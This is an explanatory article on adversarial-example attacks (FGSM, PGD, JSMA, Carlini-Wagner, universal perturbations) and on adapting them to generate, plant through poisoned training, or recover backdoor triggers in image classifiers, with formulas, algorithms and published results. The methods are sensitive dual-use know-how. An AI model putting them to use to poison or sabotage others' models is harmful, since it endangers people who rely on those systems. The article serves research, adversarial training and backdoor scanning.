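# Generating backdoor triggers with adversarial-example methods: FGSM, PGD, JSMA and Carlini-Wagner

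## Adversarial examples, backdoors and what a trigger must do

An adversarial example is a single picture that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a trained image classifier mislabels it. A backdoor trigger is a pattern, such as a sticker in one corner, that makes a classifier assign many different pictures to a class the attacker has chosen. The best-known methods for making adversarial examples are the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), projected gradient descent (PGD), the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) and the Carlini-Wagner attack. All four work on one picture at a time, but people also adapt them to search for triggers, both to attack models and to inspect them.

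### The classifier and its gradient

To a classifier a picture is a list of numbers. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write a grey picture of $h$ by $w$ pixels as $hw$ brightness values between 0 and 1. A colour picture has three times as many, one each for red, green and blue. The network turns the list $x$ into one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, $Z(x)$. A last step, the softmax, converts them into probabilities $F(x)$, and the label $C(x)$ is the class with the highest:

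$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}, \qquad C(x) = \arg\max_i F(x)_i$$

The loss is a single number for how far this output lies from a label $t$ that somebody wants. A common choice is the cross-entropy:

$$L(x,t) = -\log F(x)_t$$

It is zero when the network gives class $t$ a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. Training lowers the loss on labelled pictures by adjusting the network's weights. An attack on a finished model leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture. To know which way to adjust it, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input:

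$$\nabla_x L(x,t) = \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_1}, \ldots, \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_n}\right)$$

The gradient has one entry for every value in the picture, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. If an entry is negative, increasing that value slightly would push the picture towards class $t$. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes taking a picture of an airplane, finding the direction in which the probability of "cat" rises, and changing the picture slightly in that direction. Computing the gradient takes little computation, since backpropagation, the procedure that training already uses to adjust weights, also yields the gradient for the input.

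### A panda, a stop sign and a small patch

The standard illustration of an adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). Adding a faint, computed pattern to a photograph of a panda made GoogLeNet, an image network of the time, classify it as a gibbon with high confidence. The pattern changed each value by 0.007, which is about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. A targeted adversarial example is an input $x'$ close to the original $x$ with $C(x') = t$, where $C$ is the classifier and $t$ is a wrong class that the attacker picked beforehand. An untargeted one only has to be misclassified.

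A backdoor is a property of the model, which does well on ordinary pictures but fails in a prearranged way when the trigger appears. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a backdoor into a detector of American traffic signs. They added copies of training pictures with a yellow square on the stop sign, labelled those copies as speed-limit signs, and trained the network on the mixture. Its average accuracy on clean pictures was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained only on clean pictures, so a customer who tested it on clean pictures would have noticed little. It classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. The group also photographed a real stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

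The Post-it is an injected trigger, which the model learned because someone tampered with its training. The trigger did not have to be a yellow square, since a picture of a bomb or a flower worked slightly better.

A natural trigger works on a model that nobody has tampered with. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched for one in a publicly available VGG16 network trained normally on ImageNet photographs. They found a patch of roughly 22 by 22 pixels that, when added to pictures of 224 by 224, made the network assign 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to a single class. Across 56 downloaded models, a few of them for text, they counted 315 natural backdoors. They attribute most of the problem to the composition of the datasets. A second group with the same lead author, Tao, Shen and colleagues, give an example of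 how this could happen in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*. If one person in a face dataset always wears the same unusual glasses, the model may learn to recognize that person by the glasses, and may then identify anyone else who wears them as that person.

It is fair to ask whether such a thing deserves the name of backdoor, since nobody built a door. Gu and colleagues drew the line at intent and called adversarial inputs bugs in non-malicious models. The natural-backdoor study answers with an analogy from software, where a hole is a vulnerability whether a developer planted it or merely slipped. Its definition has four conditions. The model is accurate on clean inputs, the trigger causes the chosen error, the same trigger works on most inputs, and a human would still give the altered picture its original label. Nobody can compute the last condition, so in practice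 the study replaces it with a limit on the size of the change. I see little at stake in the word itself, provided one always says which kind of trigger is meant. (Even "natural" has a rival use: *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) applies the phrase to datasets on which one can train backdoored models.)

### One input against all inputs

An attack that makes adversarial examples is an evasion attack: it acts on a finished model at the moment of use. It solves one small problem for each picture. A trigger has to solve one problem for all pictures together. Side by side, with $\delta$ for the change the attacker is looking for:

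$$\text{one input:}\quad \min_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta,\,t)$$

$$\text{a trigger:}\quad \min_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} L\big(A(x,\delta),\,t\big)$$

In both cases $\delta$ must also stay small in some sense. $A$ stands for whatever operation applies the trigger to a picture. For a patch it is usually

$$A(x) = (1-m)\odot x + m \odot p$$

where $p$ is the pattern, $\odot$ multiplies value by value, and $m$ is a mask, an array with entries from 0 (keep the original pixel) to 1 (replace it with the pattern). Here $m$ and $p$ together play the part of $\delta$.

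Most of the difficulty comes from the sum in the second formula. A change that moves one picture of a turtle towards "kangaroo" may move the next in a different direction, so the search has to find a direction that helps on average. A trigger is also harder to check, because it has to work on pictures the attacker has not seen. When the attack targets a single picture, the attacker can see at once whether it has worked.

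The generation set $X$ contains the clean pictures used in the search, and it is often tiny. The trigger-inversion study by Tao and colleagues used 100 pictures for two datasets of small images and 50 for ImageNet. A search can fit the peculiarities of 50 pictures without finding a trigger that works on others, and some ImageNet triggers in that study failed on every unseen picture. The result to report is therefore the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of unseen inputs from outside the target class that the model assigns to the target class when the trigger is added.

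Some definitions of attack success rate (ASR) include pictures that already belong to the target class. In a balanced test with ten classes, a trigger that did nothing could then score about 10%. Success rates for universal and label-specific triggers are also not comparable, because a universal trigger must make the model classify pictures of every class as the target, while a label-specific trigger only has to do this for one victim class, such as turtles classified as kangaroos.

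In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) designed a printed sticker that changed VGG16's classification from banana, with 97% confidence, to toaster, with 99%. They note that such a patch has to be much larger than a change made to attack a single picture, and they cite earlier work in which changing one pixel out of 1,024 fooled a classifier on most pictures. The difference is real, but this comparison exaggerates it, because the one-pixel attack could use a new pixel for each picture and count any wrong label as a success, whereas the sticker had to produce one particular label from any position in the scene. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the difference in size comes from using a single pattern for all inputs.

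### Three uses for a generated trigger

Someone who has computed a trigger can do one of three things with it, and "it worked" means something different each time.

The simplest option is to stamp the pattern on inputs to a clean model, as with the toaster sticker. The attacker needs no access to training, only the model or a stand-in for it (a surrogate model), and success is the ASR on the model under attack. But the attacker can't freely design the pattern, because the search determines what it looks like. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, call a universal perturbation of a clean model a "ghost" backdoor. They expected it to succeed much less often than an injected trigger, especially when the attacker wants one particular class. The 93.82% patch shows that this isn't always true, at least when the attacker can overwrite pixels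 rather than only tint them faintly.

Planting a trigger through poisoned training reverses the problem. The pattern stays fixed and the weights $\theta$ do the moving:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \sum_{(x,y)\,\in\, \text{clean}} L_\theta(x,y) \;+\; \sum_{x\, \in\, \text{poisoned}} L_\theta\big(A(x),\,t\big)$$

A trigger need not have any effect before training, because the model learns the link between the pattern and the class during training. Gu and colleagues needed only a single bright pixel in the corner of images of handwritten digits. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) recommends measuring the trained model's attack success rate (ASR), its accuracy on benign inputs, and the poisoning rate, which is the share of the training set that the attacker altered. An optimized pattern is worth computing only if it does better than an arbitrary one on these measures, or does equally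 well and is harder to see. A high ASR on a clean model before poisoning is at best a hint that the trigger will work well after training. The attacker may not have the right model to test on, because the victim has not trained it yet.

In the third use, a defender has a suspect model and does not know what trigger, if any, is hidden in it. Trigger inversion runs the search on that model, typically for each class that an attacker might have targeted. A high ASR is weak evidence of a backdoor because clean models have natural triggers too, so scanners look for a trigger that is exceptionally small. The scan succeeds if it distinguishes backdoored models from clean ones, even if the recovered pattern does not look like the one the attacker planted.

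The rule about small triggers is hard to reconcile with the natural-backdoor study, in which the patch on the clean VGG16 covered about a fifth of the area of the injected patch it was compared with. A scanner that flagged this clean model would be wrong if it was meant to detect tampering, but right if it was meant to detect whether someone could exploit the model.

### What "small" means

There are three usual ways to measure a change $v = x' - x$:

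$$\|v\|_0 = \#\{i : v_i \neq 0\}, \qquad \|v\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i v_i^2}, \qquad \|v\|_\infty = \max_i |v_i|$$

The L0 size of a change is the number of values changed, the L2 size is its Euclidean length, and the L-infinity size is the largest change to any one value. For colour pictures, Carlini and Wagner define the L0 size as the number of pixels in which at least one of the three colour values has changed.

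The measures can rank the same two triggers in opposite orders. Take a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, 50,176 in all. A patch of 22 by 22 pixels has an L0 size of 484 and may have an L-infinity size of 1, the maximum. A faint pattern that shifts every value by 8/255, a limit researchers often use, has an L0 size of 50,176 and an L-infinity size of about 0.03. The L2 size can be about 38 for the patch and about 12 for the faint pattern.

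A trigger meant to be printed and stuck on objects needs a small L0, so the attacker has to limit its area. Within that area the colours can be as strong as the attacker likes, because the sticker covers what lies beneath it, and strong colours better survive a change of light or a poor camera. An invisible trigger needs a small L-infinity, so that no pixel strays far from its original value. Such a pattern generally has to spread over much or all of the picture to have any effect. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the combined effect of many small changes on the network can grow with the number of values while the largest single change stays the same.

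The two aims conflict. A sticker cannot tint an entire scene by 3%, and Gao and colleagues think an invisible trigger is unlikely to survive changes in angle, distance and light when a camera captures it. In the mask formula, $m$ determines both limits. The number of non-zero entries in $m$ bounds the L0 size, and the largest entry bounds the L-infinity size, because a mask value of 0.2 can move a pixel by at most 0.2.

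None of these numbers measures what a person would notice. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge this but use them anyway, and nearly everyone since has used them too.

### Four criteria

The trigger-inversion study compares methods by how few pixels their triggers change, how high the triggers' ASR is on unseen inputs, how well the triggers work after the image is transformed, and how little computation the methods need.

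The first two are linked, because a trigger with more pixels can more easily reach a high ASR, so a fair comparison fixes one and measures the other. Robustness means that the trigger still works after ordinary handling such as rescaling and rotation. This can be hard to achieve, as a two-degree rotation disabled most of the triggers that one widely used inversion method produced. Brown and colleagues built robustness into the search by placing the patch at a random position, angle and scale at each step, so that they optimized its average effect over these placements as well as over pictures.

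Computing time matters more in some of the three uses than in others. Someone who plants a trigger computes only one pattern and can wait for it, but a scanner has to repeat the search for every possible target class. The adapted Carlini-Wagner attack needed roughly 14 hours per trigger on ImageNet. At that rate, a thousand classes would take about nineteen months on the same machine.

The list suits stickers and scanners better than it suits the rest of the field. It measures size by L0, so a universal perturbation that faintly changes the whole picture ranks last on size, however hard it is to see. All four criteria also describe a trigger's effect on an existing model. A trigger could do badly on all of them and still be an excellent choice for poisoned training, as the Post-it note was.

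## 2014 to 2017: four attacks that perturb one input at a time

FGSM appeared in 2014, JSMA in 2015, the Carlini-Wagner attack in 2016, and the current form of PGD in 2017. All four use the model's gradients, so they need its weights. Each has a targeted form that aims for a chosen label $t$, as a trigger requires.

### FGSM: one signed step

The idea behind FGSM comes from linear models. Goodfellow and colleagues consider a classifier that multiplies each value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. If an attacker may change each value by at most $\epsilon$, the sum rises most when every value moves by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. The rise is then $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of values and $m$ the average size of a weight. Deep networks are not linear, but the paper argues that they are close enough to linear around any one picture for the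 same trick to work, with the gradient in place of the weights:

$$L(x+\delta,\,t) \approx L(x,t) + \sum_i \delta_i\, \frac{\partial L(x,t)}{\partial x_i}$$

If no $\delta_i$ may exceed $\epsilon$ in size, the right-hand side is smallest when each $\delta_i$ has size $\epsilon$ and the opposite sign to its gradient entry. This gives the whole attack:

$$x' = x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,t)\big)$$

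Any value outside the range from 0 to 1 is clipped to the nearest end. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, a 2019 review, describes the formula as a single step of gradient descent within an L-infinity limit. The method computes one gradient, takes one step and stops, whether or not the label is now $t$. Because the sign discards the size of each gradient entry, a pixel that barely affects the loss changes as much as one that affects it strongly, and nearly the whole picture changes.

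The 2014 experiments used the untargeted form, which adds $\epsilon$ times the sign of the gradient for the correct label. On MNIST, a dataset of 28 by 28 pixel handwritten digits, with $\epsilon = 0.25$, a simple softmax classifier mislabelled 99.9% of the test pictures and a maxout network, which has several layers, mislabelled 89.4%. A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the way from black to white, but people can still read the digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a convolutional maxout network mislabelled 87.15% at $\epsilon = 0.1$ (after preprocessing that changed the scale of the values).

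The targeted form is much weaker, though published error rates may not show this. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, tested one-step attacks on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. The untargeted step produced error rates of 63% to 69% for perturbation limits between 2/255 and 32/255, compared with about 22% on clean images. A step towards the class the network considered least likely produced similar error rates, 69.2% at 2/255 and 70.5% at 16/255.

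These figures count every wrong label as a success, whereas Carlini and Wagner counted only pictures that received the intended label. On Inception v3, one step reached a randomly chosen target for 2% of pictures and the least likely class for none, even though they searched over $\epsilon$ for each picture. A single step towards $t$ therefore tends to push a picture out of its own class and into some third one, which is enough for evasion but not for a trigger with a chosen target.

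### PGD: many small steps inside a box

PGD repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size $\alpha$ and computes a new gradient each time, so it can follow the loss where the linear approximation no longer holds. Under an L-infinity limit, the allowed images form a box around $x$ in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$. The targeted version runs as follows.

1. Choose a random starting point $x^0$ in the box.
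2. Take a signed step, $v = x^k - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^k,t)\big)$.
3. Project $v$ back onto the box, which means moving each value that has left it to the nearest permitted value:

$$x^{k+1}_i = \min\big\{1,\; x_i+\epsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x_i-\epsilon,\; v_i\}\big\}$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had already used the same loop, without the random start, in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). They moved each value by 1/255 per step and took 10 steps for a limit of 8/255, enough to reach that limit. They aimed at the least likely class because an untargeted attack on ImageNet often produces uninteresting mistakes, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. With a limit of 16/255, the accuracy of an ordinary Inception v3 fell to 0.7%.

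Mądry, Makelov and colleagues added the random start in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). A gradient method can get stuck at a point that is better only than its neighbours, so they tested how good the results were by running the untargeted version from 100,000 random starting points for each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures. The final losses were nearly the same every time, with no extreme outliers. However, the final points were about as far apart as random points in the box, and the changes that led to them were almost at right angles to one another.

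From this they conjecture that no attack that uses only gradients will do much better than PGD within the same limit, though they concede that isolated points with a much higher loss could exist. One picture evidently has many different perturbations that work about equally well, which is encouraging for anyone looking for a trigger, but the result doesn't show that different pictures share any of them.

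They mainly measured networks they had trained on PGD examples to make them resistant. For MNIST, the limit was 0.3, with 40 steps of 0.01. The resistant network correctly classified 98.8% of clean pictures, 95.6% after FGSM, 93.2% after one run of PGD, and 89.3% when the attacker used 100 steps and the best of 20 random starts. For CIFAR-10, the limit was 8/255, with steps of 2/255. Accuracy was 87.3% on clean pictures, 56.1% after FGSM, and 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD.

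The extra steps bring only a moderate gain on these hardened networks, but they help far more when the attack aims for a chosen class on an ordinary network. When Carlini and Wagner ran the loop without a random start on Inception v3, it made the network assign a randomly chosen target class to 99% of images, compared with 2% for FGSM.

### JSMA: two pixels at a time

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, limited the number of changed pixels instead of the size of each change. For this the attacker has to know which pixels matter. FGSM uses the gradient of one number, the loss. JSMA uses the Jacobian, a table with the derivative of every class score with respect to every pixel. From this table the attack computes two quantities for each pair of pixels $p$ and $q$:

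$$\alpha_{pq} = \sum_{i\in\{p,q\}} \frac{\partial Z(x)_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \beta_{pq} = \sum_{i\in\{p,q\}}\;\sum_{j\neq t} \frac{\partial Z(x)_j}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate at which the target's score rises when both pixels get brighter, and $\beta$ is the rate at which the scores of all other classes rise, added together. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the step size in PGD.) A useful pair has a positive $\alpha$ and a negative $\beta$, and the attack picks the pair with the largest product:

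$$(p^*,q^*) = \arg\max_{(p,q)}\; \big(-\alpha_{pq}\,\beta_{pq}\big) \quad \text{subject to } \alpha_{pq}>0,\; \beta_{pq}<0$$

The attack uses pairs because very few single pixels satisfy both conditions. In the paper's example, one pixel raises the target's score at a rate of 5 but narrowly fails because it also raises the others at 0.1. A second pixel lowers the others at a rate of 6 but fails because it also lowers the target at 0.5. Together they have $\alpha = 4.5$ and $\beta = -5.9$, so the pair easily satisfies both conditions, and the product of their magnitudes is 26.55.

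The loop is greedy, meaning that it takes the best pair available at each moment and never reconsiders.

1. Start with the original picture and a list of all its pixels.
2. Compute the Jacobian for the picture as it now stands.
3. Find the best pair on the list, set both pixels to full brightness and remove them from the list.
4. Stop if the label is now $t$, if the number of changed pixels has reached a preset maximum, or if the list is empty. Otherwise return to step 2.

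The paper's formulas use the output probabilities $F$, but the group's program used the layer before the softmax because the softmax produced extreme derivatives. Carlini and Wagner criticize the use of raw scores because $\beta$ then counts all other classes equally. If brightening a pixel raised the target's score by 10 and the least likely class's score by 15, JSMA would avoid the pixel, even though the least likely class had no chance of becoming the prediction.

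Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on a version of LeNet, an early convolutional network, with 30,000 MNIST digits. They tried to turn each digit into each of the nine others, 270,000 attempts in all, changing at most 14.5% of the pixels. The attack succeeded in 97.10% of the attempts, and each attempt took less than a second. Successful attempts changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 out of 784, which is the figure given in the abstract. The average over all attempts, including failures, was 4.44%.

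Other digits were hard to turn into a 1 or a 7 and easy to turn into a 0, 8 or 9. Darkening pixels instead of brightening them reduced the success rate to 64.7%. When the group started from a completely black image, the pixels that JSMA brightened for 0, 2, 3 and 5 formed recognizable digits, so for those classes the attack was to some extent drawing the target.

The changes are visible because each altered pixel becomes pure white, but people can still read most of the digits. In a test, paid online participants correctly named 95.3% of unaltered digits, about 90% of digits with up to 14.29% of their pixels changed, and 71% of digits with more changed than that.

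### Carlini-Wagner: the smallest change that works

FGSM and PGD fix a limit and do what they can inside it. The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack looks for the smallest change that produces the label $t$, by minimizing the size of the change and a penalty for the wrong label together:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, f(x+\delta)$$

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

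The difference inside $f$ is the logit margin, the amount by which the target's score trails the highest score of any other class. With $\kappa = 0$, the penalty is zero once the target's score matches that highest score, and the search then only shrinks the change. With a larger $\kappa$, the penalty reaches zero only when the target leads by $\kappa$. Carlini and Wagner used $\kappa = 0$ for their main results, but a larger value helps when the attacker has to work on a surrogate model. They trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the data. The share of adversarial examples for the first network that also worked on the second rose steadily until $\kappa$ reached about 20, where it was close to 100%.

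Carlini and Wagner chose the margin after comparing seven loss functions, including the cross-entropy, which earlier attacks had used and which did worst. They argue that a loss based on the softmax output is almost flat around the original image and steep near the adversarial one, so no single value of $c$ balances the two terms throughout the search. This argument fits the target's probability $F(x)_t$ better than its logarithm, because the cross-entropy $-\log F(x)_t$ can have a large gradient even when the probability is tiny. But the cross-entropy also keeps rewarding higher confidence after the label has changed, when the search should be shrinking the perturbation.

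The constant $c$ controls how much weight the attack gives to reaching the target label relative to keeping the change small. If $c$ is too small, the picture barely changes and keeps its label, and if it is too large, the attack succeeds but changes the picture more than necessary. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1 and always succeeded with $c$ above 1, but distortion grew as $c$ increased. The attack therefore uses binary search to find the smallest $c$ that works, trying a lower value after a success and a higher one after a failure. When they compared loss functions, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of $c$ for each picture and ran 10,000 steps of Adam, a standard optimizer, for each value, a total of 200,000 gradient steps per picture compared with one for FGSM.

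One difficulty remains, which is that every value must stay between 0 and 1. PGD handles this by clipping. Carlini and Wagner instead replace the picture with a new variable $w$:

$$x' = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w)+1\big), \qquad \delta = x' - x$$

Since $\tanh$ always lies between $-1$ and 1, the optimizer can change $w$ freely and still produce a valid picture. Clipping can interfere with optimizers that use momentum, because it changes the picture without updating the momentum. In practice, with the logit margin as the loss, clipping after every step did about as well as $\tanh$.

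### The L0 version: freezing pixels

The number of changed pixels has no useful gradient, since it jumps by 1 as soon as a pixel changes. Carlini and Wagner get around this by running the L2 attack repeatedly on fewer and fewer pixels.

1. Allow every pixel to change.
2. Run the L2 attack on the allowed pixels. If it fails, return the last successful result and stop.
3. Compute the gradient $g = \nabla f(x+\delta)$ at the adversarial picture just found.
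4. Freeze the pixel that contributed least, so that it keeps its original value from now on, and return to step 2:

$$i^* = \arg\min_i\, |g_i\,\delta_i|$$

The product estimates a pixel's contribution as the effect of a unit change multiplied by the amount of change. Simply freezing the pixel that had changed least left 1.5 times as many altered pixels at the end. (The paper prints the product without the absolute value. A pixel that helps lower $f$ has a negative product, however, so the bare minimum would select the most helpful pixel, contrary to the paper's own description.)

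The L0 version starts $c$ at a very low value, such as $10^{-4}$, and doubles it until the L2 attack succeeds or $c$ passes a ceiling such as $10^{10}$, instead of using binary search. Each new run also starts from the previous solution. This warm start saves much of the computation because freezing one more pixel changes the solution only slightly.

JSMA starts with no changed pixels and adds them, while this loop starts with every pixel changed and removes them. The loop has the advantage of judging each pixel as part of a perturbation that already works, but it requires a complete optimization in every round.

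Carlini and Wagner give no exact running times because they had written only some attacks to run hundreds of images in parallel, which they thought would make a comparison unfair. They report that the L0 attack was 2 to 10 times slower than their own optimized version of JSMA, which was 50 times faster than the public implementation they started from. The L0 attack took about as long as the L2 attack from a single starting point on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but was "substantially slower" on ImageNet. Every attack took at most a few minutes per image.

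That last statement is hard to reconcile with the loop as written. An Inception picture has 299 by 299 pixels, or 89,401, and the attack ended with an average of 410 changed pixels for a random target, so freezing one pixel per round would take about 89,000 rounds. The paper's overview describes fixing "some pixels" in each round, so the program may have frozen many at once on large pictures. A literal implementation of the detailed description should take much longer.

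### Results from one set of experiments

The success rates in the original papers are not comparable, because the networks, limits and definitions of success differ. Carlini and Wagner compared the older attacks with their own on 1,000 images from each of three datasets. They used two convolutional networks of their own, with 99.5% accuracy on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10, and a public Inception v3 network for ImageNet. The table gives the average size of the change in successful attacks on randomly chosen target classes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Success rates are in brackets.

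| Attack | Measure | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | L-infinity | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |
| Iterated FGSM, without random start | L-infinity | 0.19 (100%) | 0.014 (100%) | 0.01 (99%) |
| JSMA, using logits | L0 | 56 (100%) | 58 (100%) | could not run |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | L2 | 1.76 (100%) | 0.33 (100%) | 0.96 (100%) |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | L0 | 16 (100%) | 13 (100%) | 410 (100%) |

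In Carlini and Wagner's tests, JSMA succeeds more often than in its own paper, but it changes an average of 56 pixels on MNIST instead of 32. The average is higher partly because Carlini and Wagner counted successes regardless of how many pixels changed, including hard cases that would have exceeded the original 14.5% limit. The networks also differ. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack needed fewer than a third as many pixels as JSMA on the same MNIST images. JSMA could not run on ImageNet because searching all pairs of values would take about $2^{36}$ operations at every step.

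Results for random targets also don't show how much the choice of target class matters. When the target was the class to which Inception v3 assigned the lowest probability, the L0 attack still always succeeded, but it changed an average of 5,200 pixels, nearly 6% of the image.

### What each attack was built for

Goodfellow and colleagues wanted a fast attack so that they could train on adversarial examples, which requires generating new ones throughout training. FGSM was fast enough to make this practical. Training on FGSM examples reduced the maxout network's error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.

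This protection was narrow. Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 on one-step examples, and it classified 74.5% of pictures correctly after a one-step attack with a limit of 8/255, but only 3.0% after the iterated, targeted attack with the same limit. Mądry and colleagues therefore built their defence around PGD, which they chose for its strength within a fixed bound. To withstand every permitted change, a network has to be trained on something close to the worst one.

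JSMA was meant for attackers who can alter only a few features. Papernot and colleagues mention malware, where a program file is harder to alter than a picture. Carlini and Wagner built their attacks to test defences, in particular defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. All three versions, for the L2, L0 and L-infinity norms, succeeded against it every time.

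Of the four methods, JSMA and the L0 version of Carlini-Wagner come closest to producing a sticker because they keep the number of changed pixels small. But neither requires those pixels to be close together, so they can be scattered across the picture, and their positions are chosen for that picture alone.

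## From 2017: one perturbation for a whole set of inputs

Mądry and colleagues found that one picture has many perturbations that work about equally well, which left open whether different pictures share any of them. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016), which appeared at a computer-vision conference in 2017, showed that they do. It introduced the universal adversarial perturbation (UAP), one small change that alters a classifier's label for most pictures it is added to. The new labels can be anything, so a UAP is not yet a trigger, but the method needs little modification to search for one.

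### A loop over pictures

The method starts with the perturbation $v = 0$ and builds it up from small corrections, going through a generation set one picture at a time.

1. Take the next picture $x_i$. If $x_i+v$ already has a different label from $x_i$, go on to the next picture.
2. Otherwise find the smallest extra change that alters the label:

$$\Delta v_i = \arg\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to } C(x_i+v+r) \neq C(x_i)$$

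3. Add $\Delta v_i$ to $v$ and project the sum back inside the size limit.
4. At the end of the set, compute the fooling rate, which is the share of pictures whose label changes under $v$. Stop if it is high enough, and otherwise go through the set again.

For step 2 the group used DeepFool. This attack treats the boundaries between classes as flat near the picture, steps towards the nearest one, and repeats. The projection clips $v$ under an L-infinity limit, as in PGD, and scales it down under an L2 limit. Each correction is computed for one picture and can undo an earlier success, so a single pass is rarely enough.

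The group computed its perturbations from 10,000 ImageNet training pictures, ten per class on average, and tested them on the 50,000 validation pictures. The L-infinity limit was 10 on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across six networks, the fooling rate on the validation pictures ranged from 77.8% for VGG-19 to 93.7% for VGG-F, always within two percentage points of the rate on the pictures used to compute the perturbation. Size alone does not explain these rates, since random perturbations with an L2 size of 2,000, about 4% of an average picture's, fooled CaffeNet on only 10% of pictures, while a UAP of the same size fooled it on 85%.

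The fooling rate is generous because it counts any change of label, even from a wrong label to the correct one. An attack success rate (ASR) would count only pictures assigned to the target class. But the UAPs were closer to triggers than their definition required. They were computed without a target, but the one for GoogLeNet sent most pictures to a few "dominant" labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these labels occupy large regions of the space of possible pictures.

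The attacker can choose the label $t$ by changing two steps of the loop. Step 1 then skips a picture only if its label is already $t$, and step 2 looks for the smallest extra change that produces $t$. The loop can also use attacks other than DeepFool. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes the loop as a procedure that runs some other attack on each picture, and gives FGSM as an example.

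### Averaging the loss

The loop is slow, since it runs a complete attack on every picture that still has its original label, and it has no guarantee of converging. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, replaced it with gradient steps on the average loss. Their attack is untargeted, so it raises the loss for each picture's own label $y_i$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min\big\{L(x_i+\delta,\,y_i),\; \beta\big\}$$

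Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so without the cap $\beta$, a perturbation could reach a high average loss by making the model extremely wrong on one picture while having little effect on the others. Once a picture's loss exceeds $\beta$, it stops contributing to the gradient, and the next steps depend on the rest of the set. On Inception v3, a cap of 9 produced a stronger attack than no cap.

Each step averages the gradients over a minibatch, a small random sample of the generation set, then moves $\delta$ accordingly and projects it back inside the limit. Shafahi and colleagues compared this with the original loop on 5,000 ImageNet pictures, running each method for ten passes through the set. On Inception v1, which classified 69.7% of clean validation pictures correctly, the gradient method took 482 seconds and reduced accuracy to 19.8%. The loop took 9,856 seconds and reduced it only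 to 40.7%. The speed advantage was smaller on VGG16, where the gradient method took 953 seconds and the loop 6,076. The paper reports an average speed-up of 13 times. Both methods stopped after ten passes, so the loop might have matched the gradient method's results with more time.

The type of step also affected how far accuracy fell. In a test on CIFAR-10, plain gradient steps reduced a network's accuracy from 95.2% to 42.6%, while signed steps reduced it to 13.8%. Adam and gradient steps with momentum did about as well as signed steps.

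Shafahi and colleagues wanted a fast method so that they could train networks to withstand UAPs. During training, their method updates the perturbation once for each update of the weights. On CIFAR-10, a network trained this way classified 91.8% of pictures correctly under universal attack, compared with 9.2% for an ordinary network.

A trigger needs the loss for the target class to fall, so the maximum becomes a minimum and $t$ replaces $y_i$:

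$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min\big\{L(x_i+\delta,\,t),\; \beta\big\}$$

This changes the cap's effect as well as the sign. In the untargeted attack, the pictures above the cap are those the perturbation has already fooled, whereas in the targeted attack they are the pictures furthest from the target. The cap still prevents one picture with a very high loss from dominating the average, but that picture then stops influencing the perturbation unless steps computed for the others happen to bring its loss below $\beta$.

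A cap set too low can also prevent the search from starting. A loss of 9 means a probability of $e^{-9}$, or about 0.012%. With a thousand classes, a network may easily give an unrelated target less than that on every clean picture, and then all the gradients are zero. The value that worked for the untargeted attack is therefore a poor default for a trigger.

### The general conversion

In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) compute targeted UAPs by running PGD on minibatches. They note that a UAP differs technically from an ordinary adversarial perturbation only in using one vector for all inputs. Any gradient-based attack can be made universal in the same way.

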